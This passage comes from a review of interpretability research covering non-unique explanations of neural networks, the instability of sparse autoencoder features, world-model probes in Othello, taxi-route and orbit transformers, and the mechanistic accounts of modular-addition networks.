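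The rotated numbers are no longer independent when the lamp is on, so a method that looks for axes independent in both groups will reject them. The note only has to correlate with a change that affects walls and floors differently, and doesn't have to mention either. Researchers call this kind of note an auxiliary variable.

Paired pictures also help. If we photograph a room before and after someone repaints the wall, only $z_1$ changes in the original code, but both numbers change in the rotated code. A method that explains each pair with as few changes as possible will therefore return the original axes. Joshi and colleagues note that such methods recover concepts only up to order and scale, and can't separate two concepts, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, if they always change together.

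Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, combined an auxiliary variable with sparse connections between concepts. They studied text-to-image generators, and their guiding principle is causal minimality: of all the causal models that explain the data, the true one is the simplest. In their framework, concepts form levels, and each higher-level concept is an effect of its parts. A bicycle, for example, results from wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement. They assume four things about the process that produced the data:

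- An image contains enough information to recover every concept.
- The probabilities of the concepts vary smoothly.
- Changing a higher-level concept affects its parts in varied ways. A concept with $n$ parts needs at least $n + 1$ values whose effects on the parts are sufficiently different.
- Connections are sparse. For every part, some group of higher-level concepts has that part in common and no other. "Bicycle" and "cart" might share only wheels.

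Now take another model that produces the same data, meets the first two conditions, and gives each concept no more parts than the true model does. Kong's team proved that its concepts must match the true ones at every level:

$$\hat{z}_i = h_i(z_{\pi(i)})$$

Here $\pi$ changes the order of the concepts and each $h_i$ is a reversible change of scale. The text prompt is the auxiliary variable that identifies the top level, which then identifies the next level, and so on down. Intuitively, the fourth condition rules out cases such as knights and horses always appearing together in the training pictures, which would lead a model to learn them as a single concept.

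They applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training sparse autoencoders at three stages of denoising and connecting the features with a standard causal discovery algorithm. Steering with a feature from an early, noisy stage changed a cat's whole face, while steering with one from a late stage changed only its eyes. The degree of sparsity affected how much of the image the features covered. In pictures of pandas, they covered 48% with 10 features active at a time, compared with 26% with 4 and 37% with 100. Allowing 10 also gave the least overlap between features.

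These results show that the features are useful for editing, but they are weak evidence that the explanation is unique. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions about an unobserved process may be impossible to check directly. The theorem requires a limit on how many parts a concept has, which is different from limiting how many features are active at once. A more direct test of uniqueness would repeat the whole procedure with new random seeds and check whether it produced the same graph.

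### Every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can try every explanation of a given type if the network is small enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each.

They first looked for circuits. They cut out every possible part of the network that connected the inputs to the output, ran it alone, and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. Then they tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. A single unit can often pass for several gates. Take a unit that computes $h = a + 2b$ from the two inputs:

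| $a$ | $b$ | $h$ | "On" above 0.5 | "On" above 1.5 | "On" above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | | **Gate** | $a$ OR $b$ | copy of $b$ | $a$ AND $b$ |

The unit's activations give no reason to choose one threshold over another, but each choice limits how later units can be interpreted. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

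They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. For example, one can compute XOR as "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". They tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, the swaps of intermediate results used in causal abstraction. They found that 159 ways of locating an algorithm in the network passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

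Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations that perfectly matched an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

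These totals overstate the real disagreement. A circuit with a useless extra connection counts as a second circuit, and a test of minimality would presumably remove many of these. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from a little added noise), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though not significantly beyond four gates. But choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and both algorithms passed a causal test that many researchers would accept as strong evidence. More flexible maps between algorithm and network would make this worse, since Sutter and colleagues proved that such maps can make almost any algorithm fit.

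Language models trained on ordinary text show a milder form of the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Patching 12 chosen neurons with their activations from the first-step question made three small models favour "Simba" over "Scar". Across all the questions, such patches flipped the preference in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the preference alone. This was more common when the model was less confident in its answer, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

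### Features that change with the seed

Some researchers have hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a model's true features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical.

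The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160m and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features. Across nine runs on Pythia-160m, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in no other run. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The overlap was smaller for larger autoencoders and greater for an older design, which penalises the total strength of the features instead of fixing how many can be active.

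Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappear. About 52% of the features in a typical autoencoder had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

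The unstable features were a version of the rotation problem. Individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Rotation may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. More training doesn't seem to eliminate these features, since their share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

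They also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, where almost no features were stable across seeds. Agreement between seeds can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones, which Heap and colleagues found description scores often fail to do.

Changing the size of an autoencoder also changes its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They found that small autoencoders are incomplete. When they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, the features with no close match in the smaller one usually improved its reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in an autoencoder half its size.

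Larger autoencoders have a different problem, because they can combine simple features into compound ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each as a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. A blue square is then

$$h = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$$

An autoencoder with six features, one for each colour and each shape, represents a blue square with "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. One with nine features, one for each combination, uses only "blue square" at strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower with nine features, even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

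Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into several others, including features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It explained only about 55% of the variation in the first autoencoder's directions, so these breakdowns are far from exact. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

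### Differences that may not be disagreements

Two circuits can contain different connections and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, some using common words and others using rare words. The task was simple copying, in which the model sees "A B C D" and later has to continue "A B C" with "D". Connections found with common words also helped with rare ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the performance.

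The tests could have missed real differences, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In the six networks where ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, the same tests detected the difference. Their conclusion that the copying circuits share one mechanism is therefore convincing at the level of connections between components, though the circuits could still differ within a component.

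*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers have to make when looking for a circuit, all within a defensible range, and the resulting circuits for the same task were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers who claim that two explanations are equivalent therefore need to test that claim.

The two explanations may also describe different levels. One that uses "blue" and "square" separately needn't conflict with one that uses "blue square". The choice of level still affects what an explanation can do. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components are consistent across inputs but look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from input to input. A difference in level can't account for the conflicting explanations of the XOR network, because Méloux's team deliberately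 kept the level and the behaviour to be explained fixed.

A pragmatist can reasonably say that a conflict between two explanations doesn't matter if they make the same predictions in every case. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but lead to the same predictions. Explanations of networks, however, often agree only on the cases that somebody has tried. In the adding network, for example, a second swap separated two explanations that had both passed the first.

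### When a second explanation undermines completeness

Two different explanations can both be complete by the working definition given earlier. For example, we can describe a room by its wall brightness and floor brightness, or by its overall brightness and the contrast between wall and floor. Both pairs contain the same information, and each predicts the result of every possible edit to the room. Researchers can use whichever pair is more convenient, unless they want to claim that one pair of axes is the only correct one.

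If two explanations instead name separate parts of the network, and each part is enough to produce the behaviour, both explanations are incomplete, like the one that named only one of the two smile units. Yavuz's separate groups of neurons raise the same worry. The right response is to combine both parts in one explanation and test it again.

If two explanations describe the same part of the network as computing different things, at most one can be right wherever their predictions differ. Until an experiment distinguishes between them, neither can be a complete account of the algorithm, even if both reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly.

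Non-uniqueness most weakens claims that a model lacks a particular feature. If about a third of an autoencoder's features appear in none of eight other runs, failing to find a feature for deception in one list is weak evidence that the model has none. This undercuts the hope, cited by Paulo and Belrose, that listing all of a model's features would let researchers check that it will never lie. Combining several lists makes the search more thorough if researchers keep the unstable features. Gerasimov's team built an autoencoder from the most stable features of many runs, and it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Such a list would be a good summary of what the model usually represents but a poor place to look for rarely active features, which are more likely to be unstable and therefore left out.

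## Does explaining the latent space tell us everything the model has learned?

A latent code only has to record what differs between outputs. In a model that draws rooms, one number might set the colour of the wall and another the size of the object. No number has to record that walls meet floors in a straight line, because this is true of every room and the decoder's weights can encode it. Someone could therefore explain every number in the code and still know nothing about how the model draws a wall.

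"What the model has learned" can therefore mean at least three things:

- the information in its codes and activations, such as the colour of the wall;
- the computation in its weights, such as the steps that turn a colour into a shaded wall;
- its disposition to generalise, meaning what it would do with unfamiliar inputs, or after some further training on a new task.

A catalogue of labelled units, like the map of learned objects in *GAN Dissection*, mainly concerns information.

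### When the decoder ignores its code

Information and computation come furthest apart in a failure called posterior collapse. It affects variational autoencoders whose decoders write the output one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines it as a state in which, for every text $x$,

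$$q(z|x) = p(z)$$

The encoder produces the same bell curve of codes for every text, so the code contains no information about the text. The decoder also does not use the code, which *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) writes as $p(x|z) \approx p(x)$.

A small example shows why training allows this. Suppose half of all texts are "AA" and the other half are "BB". Training a VAE amounts to minimising the number of bits needed to describe a text, which is the bits for the code (the KL divergence) plus the bits for the text once the code is known.

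| How the decoder picks letters | Code | Cost of code | Cost of text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each one separately | Ignored | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each one separately | Used | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The second after seeing the first | Used | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The second after seeing the first | Ignored | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A decoder that picks each letter separately needs the code to make the letters match, but a decoder that sees the first letter does equally well without it. In practice, ignoring the code can even lower the loss, because a real encoder only approximates the ideal distribution of codes for each text, which adds to the loss.

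*Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) explains that a decoder expressive enough to model the data alone can learn to ignore the code. This problem is especially common with text, according to *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019), and its usual sign is a KL divergence close to zero.

Saying that a collapsed code is random noise explains it completely. The model may still write fluent sentences, and everything it has learned about grammar is in the decoder.

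Researchers could study the decoder's activations instead, which would recover a lot, since the decoder has to carry information about the sentence somewhere. But each activation comes from a particular text. It might show that the model has represented the subject as plural, while the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs concerns what the weights do with such activations in every text.

### What a network discards or never produces

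Learning also involves discarding irrelevant information. A network that recognises faces should give the same answer in sunlight and in shade, so it helps to ignore the lighting. A list of the features in its activations would not show that it had learned to do this, because the activations would no longer contain information about the lighting.

Rombach, Esser and Ommer, in *Making Sense of CNNs*, developed a way to make such losses visible in networks that recognise images:

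1. Train an autoencoder whose code $\bar{z}$ keeps nearly everything in the image.
2. Train a reversible network that takes the recogniser's activation $z$ and extracts from $\bar{z}$ the part $v$ that $z$ lacks. Training makes $v$ follow a bell curve.
3. Keep $z$ fixed, draw many random values of $v$, and decode each combination into a picture.

Features that stay the same across these pictures are in $z$, and the network has discarded those that change. The layers of a face recogniser were compared by generating 250 samples for each of 100 photographs and measuring how much the samples varied. The method also works on very abstract layers. Pictures it generated from the final output of AlexNet, an early image classifier, scored 27.4 on a measure of realism (lower is better), compared with 352.6 for an older method. However, the method depends on the autoencoder, because it cannot reveal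 that the network has lost a detail if $\bar{z}$ lacks that detail too.

Similarly, if no code in a generator's latent space produces a picture with a person in it, exploring that space won't reveal that people are missing. In 2019, David Bau and several co-authors looked for such gaps by comparing how often different objects appear in the training photographs and in the generated pictures. They found that a generator trained on churches tended to leave out people, cars and fences. They needed the training data as well as the model to find this.

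### Boards and beliefs

Activations can also contain more information than the training task seems to need. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. Their probes could predict the state of each square from the activations. When they edited the activations to flip a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, so the model was using this information.

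In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues found something similar in transformers trained on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process would assign a probability to each hidden state. With three states, these beliefs correspond to a point in a triangle. A linear map from the activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal pattern that the observer's beliefs would form. In one process, the activations also differed between beliefs that lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones.

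Finding world structure in a model's activations doesn't tell us how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations, though. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested two of the Othello models, one trained on championship games and the other on artificial ones. They did similarly well at predicting legal moves and on probes for the board. But when the researchers replaced some of the models' moves with other legal moves, the model trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

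### A taxi model with a good map

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, and probes identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

However, legal moves are weak evidence of a map. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a player can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, still makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

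A stricter test compares two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model trained on random routes scored 0.50 and one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. The map that researchers drew from the random-route model's directions had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The shortest-route model gave valid routes 99% of the time without detours, but only 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, and 8% when the chance was 10%.

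They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-route model's activations and found a highly accurate map. They computed a direction $u$ for each of about 4,500 intersections, then tried to move the taxi from intersection $X$ to intersection $T$ by editing the activations:

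$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

In 200 test scenes, the model then made the turn that leads from $T$ to the destination 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the directions were those of random intersections. The model had also learned most of the streets. When the team inserted one intersection's direction and gave the model a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets.

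The bad routes came mainly from errors in how the model tracked its position. The directions for different intersections overlap because they share a small part of the activation space. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then make a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. Strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout the ride raised success with detours from 63% to 72% and the route-comparison score from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, although many failures remained.

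Someone with an accurate account of this model's map would therefore have expected better directions than it gives. Conversely, its bad directions made the map look worse than it was. The original verdict holds up better for the shortest-route model. Using their own method, Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 13% of its intersections with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for the random-route model.

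### A planet model without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws explained those shapes and also applied to new problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned Newton's laws.

Their test, the inductive-bias probe, concerns a model's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. Unlike the probes discussed so far, it changes the model:

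1. Choose a world model that assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to each input $x$. For Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets $D$ in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which gives a function $\hat{m}_D$.
4. Check whether these functions treat inputs with similar states alike and inputs with different states differently.

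If the number of states is finite and the outputs are yes or no, step 4 gives two scores:

$$R = P(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x'))$$

$$D_{\text{diff}} = 1 - P(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x'))$$

Both are needed, since a model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect $R$ but a $D_{\text{diff}}$ of zero.

Vafa's team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. But after fine-tuning on 100 small datasets, its outputs were often similar for very different Newtonian states and different for similar ones.

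They then fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Trained on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. For one sample, the formula made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and not on distance. Each of the other four samples produced a different nonsensical formula. A simple method with access to the true states recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible with the data provided.

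The team also applied their test to new Othello models. Even when a model fine-tuned to predict the board got it wrong, the predicted board often had the same legal moves as the real one. The models also tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. This suggests that the models had learned a coarser version of the board, which makes sense for models trained to predict the next move.

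But a model can score low and still have learned a great deal that helps with new tasks. Training on Othello games didn't improve the transformer's scores. Its $R$ was 0.70, compared with 0.71 for an untrained copy, and its $D_{\text{diff}}$ was 0.62, compared with 0.84. Yet when both had to learn which player had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. Across different types of network, however, better scores went with better performance on such tasks.

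### Changing the training or the test

The orbit result depended partly on how the team had presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the model represented space poorly. A linear probe on its token vectors could explain only about 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clusters.

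Liu's team trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding some noise so the models would learn to recover from their own errors. They also varied how many past positions the models could use. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ of linear probes for two kinds of quantity.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

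The model with 100 positions seems to have worked like Kepler, fitting an ellipse and continuing it. With only two positions, a model has little choice but to work like Newton. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

$$x_{i+1} \approx 2x_i - x_{i-1} + a(x_i)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the model only has to learn the acceleration $a$, which is proportional to the force. The Kepler-like model made better long-range predictions, which shows that better predictions don't imply that a model has learned a deeper law. However, all these orbits had a sun of the same mass, and the probes measured only what information the models encoded, so the experiment doesn't show that the Newton-like model would apply its forces to a new problem.

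Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, instead questioned the test. They repeated the original experiment and trained a linear probe on the model's activations without changing the model. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, the probe's predictions of force correlated with the true values at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. When they fine-tuned the whole model to predict force, its own predictions correlated at 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's information about speed and distance, which the force depends on, but left its information about mass intact.

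They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That is a good objection to the test on our solar system, but it is less convincing for the test that produced the strange formulas, because Vafa's team varied the star's mass in that test. A law recovered from the probe's predictions included a $1/r^2$ term, but also a term that doesn't belong in Newton's law.

Fine-tuning can also add knowledge that the original model lacked. For a simulated supernova that the original models predicted badly, probes on their activations reached a correlation of only about 0.2, but fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. A fine-tuned model's performance therefore depends on the new data and the training method as well as on what the original model knew.

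These results are compatible with the original ones. The information about force was in the activations, but the model didn't rely on it when fine-tuned on a new task in the usual way. Internò and colleagues show that this failure is poor evidence that the information was missing. It is still good evidence about how the model generalises after that kind of fine-tuning.

### The same picture from different networks

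Two networks can also give the same output for every possible input but work differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel reveals its full behaviour, and each hidden unit's values across the pixels can be displayed as a picture too.

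One of the networks Kumar's team studied draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. The team then used ordinary gradient-based training to produce another network that takes the same inputs and draws the same skull, but its hidden units looked very different.

They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The Picbreeder network was closer to what they call a unified factored representation, with one piece for each concept and little interference between pieces.

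This matters for further learning. Imagine two networks that each draw a butterfly with two wings of brightness 1. The first uses one weight for both wings, and the second has a separate weight for each:

$$\text{unified: } (w, w) \qquad \text{fractured: } (u, v), \quad u = v = 1$$

If both networks are then trained on a single new fact, that the left wing should have brightness 2, $w$ becomes 2 in the unified network and both wings brighten. In the fractured network, only $u$ changes, so only the left wing brightens. The two networks already differed in how they would generalise, even when they computed the same picture.

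When Kumar's team varied the weights in the real networks, changes to the Picbreeder network were much better at varying the underlying concepts while keeping the picture coherent. The team hypothesizes that large models have the same problem, but evidence from a network that draws one skull can't show whether they do.

Later experiments suggest that the organisation does affect learning. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), networks learned functions symmetric about zero, and penalising hidden units for responding differently to $x$ and $-x$ made the networks forget less. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), transformers trained with an extra objective meant to encourage unified representations generalised in less than a tenth of the training steps they needed with only weight decay, a standard way to encourage generalisation. The extra objective could have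 helped for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with symmetric functions, where the researchers knew which regularity the units ought to share.

### The evidence that each claim needs

| Claim about what a model has learned | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Its activations contain certain information | Probes on the unchanged model that beat probes on raw inputs and on a copy with random weights | Success after fine-tuning |
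| Its weights carry out a certain computation | Interventions that test the whole explanation, including on unusual inputs | Accurate probes or correct outputs |
| It will generalise in a certain way | Tests on unfamiliar inputs, and further training with varied data, compared with an untrained copy | An accurate map in the activations |

Claims that a model has not learned something need different evidence. A probe may fail because it is too simple, and fine-tuning may erase the knowledge it was meant to reveal. To show that a generator has never learned to draw people, researchers would have to compare its pictures with the training data and then try to produce a person by editing its activations.

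A complete account of the weights would in principle cover generalisation too, because anyone who also knew the new data and the training method could calculate what the model would do after further training. But that calculation is the training itself, so it explains as little as a list of every multiplication used to generate a smile. A useful explanation would let us predict the result without running the training. The account of the taxi model partly does this, because knowing that the model's position signal weakens on long rides far from the destination lets us predict where it will go wrong.

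## Has any network been completely explained?

Nobody has completely explained a full-sized generator of images or text. The best candidates for a complete explanation are small networks that do one narrow task, usually a kind of arithmetic. Even for these networks, the first explanations had gaps that later researchers found and filled.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this on a "clock" with 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

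The network turns each number $a$ into an angle $wa$, which it stores as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. It then adds the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

On a 12-hour clock with $w = 30°$, the number 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The first identity gives $0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87$ and the second gives $-0.87 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is one o'clock. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the right answer.

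With only one value of $w$, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well. Adding a second value, such as 150°, separates them:

| Answer to 10 + 3 | Score, $w = 30°$ | Score, $w = 150°$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The real network uses five values of $w$, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies.

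The evidence for this account is much better than the evidence for most circuit explanations. A sum of five such waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one key frequency significantly increased the loss, while removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short trigonometric formula explained more than 85% of the variation in activation, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

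That left 79 neurons without a good formula. More importantly, nobody had explained how the neurons multiply two cosines when each neuron can only add up its inputs and set negative totals to zero.

### The same task with a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm. They used 59 numbers and fixed the network's attention to always give the two input numbers equal weight. This network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

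On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or one o'clock. However, the midpoint is close to the centre when the numbers are far apart on the circle, which weakens the score:

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The method fails when the two numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the answers differ. The network gets around this by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

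Zhong and colleagues call the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza. When they restricted their network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. They also found networks that don't arrange the numbers in a circle. An explanation of one network may therefore fail for another with the same task and almost the same design.

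Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the neurons do in Pizza networks. Each neuron has its own angle $\phi$. Leaving out the factor that depends on $a-b$, its activation is proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(w(a+b)/2 + \phi)]$, and it raises or lowers the score of each answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos(wc + 2\phi)$. Adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

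$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron is like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. No neuron multiplies anything, but together the neurons produce the score the network needs.

The approximation's actual error was 3–5%. But Yip and colleagues could only use their explanation to prove that the error was at most 48–70% without trying every input. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and these errors partly cancel out. The researchers don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently, so they still don't fully understand why the network is so accurate.

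They also found a gap in the Pizza account. The scores of their complete network fitted the Clock formula better ($R^2 = 0.98$) than the Pizza formula (0.86). This was because most neurons also had a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which raises the right answer's score most when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong's team had noticed such extra circles but thought they hardly affected the network's answers. The team had measured their 99% on a network cut down to one circle, so that test couldn't show what the extra circles contributed to the scores.

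The integral explanation doesn't cover every network either. Of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, 100 had the expected match between input and output frequencies in every neuron.

The closest case to an image generator is a diffusion model that learned modular addition with pictures of numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that this model also represents numbers as waves and combines them with trigonometric identities. The detailed analysis covers only the case where each number has a single fixed picture and the model produces the picture in one step. It therefore explains how the model adds, but not how a diffusion model produces varied pictures over many steps.

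### Two explanations of the same networks

Clock arithmetic is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another example is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network trained on $S_5$ receives two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and must output the single rearrangement $xy$ that has the same effect as both together.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the trigonometric account to such networks. It proposed that they represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the clock network adds angles, but it didn't explain how the neurons multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the same kind of network. They found that each neuron corresponds to a set of rearrangements, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. The neuron's inputs cancel out when $xy$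 belongs to the set; otherwise, the neuron favours answers outside the set.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both accounts describe real features of the weights but leave out how the neurons work together. In the simplest circuit for $S_5$, there is one neuron for each combination of an object $j$ and a position $i$, which makes 25 in all. Apart from scaling, each neuron follows two rules:

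- If $xy$ moves object $j$ to position $i$, the neuron is off.
- If the neuron is on, it subtracts its activation from the score of every answer that moves $j$ to $i$, and adds a quarter of its activation to the score of every other answer.

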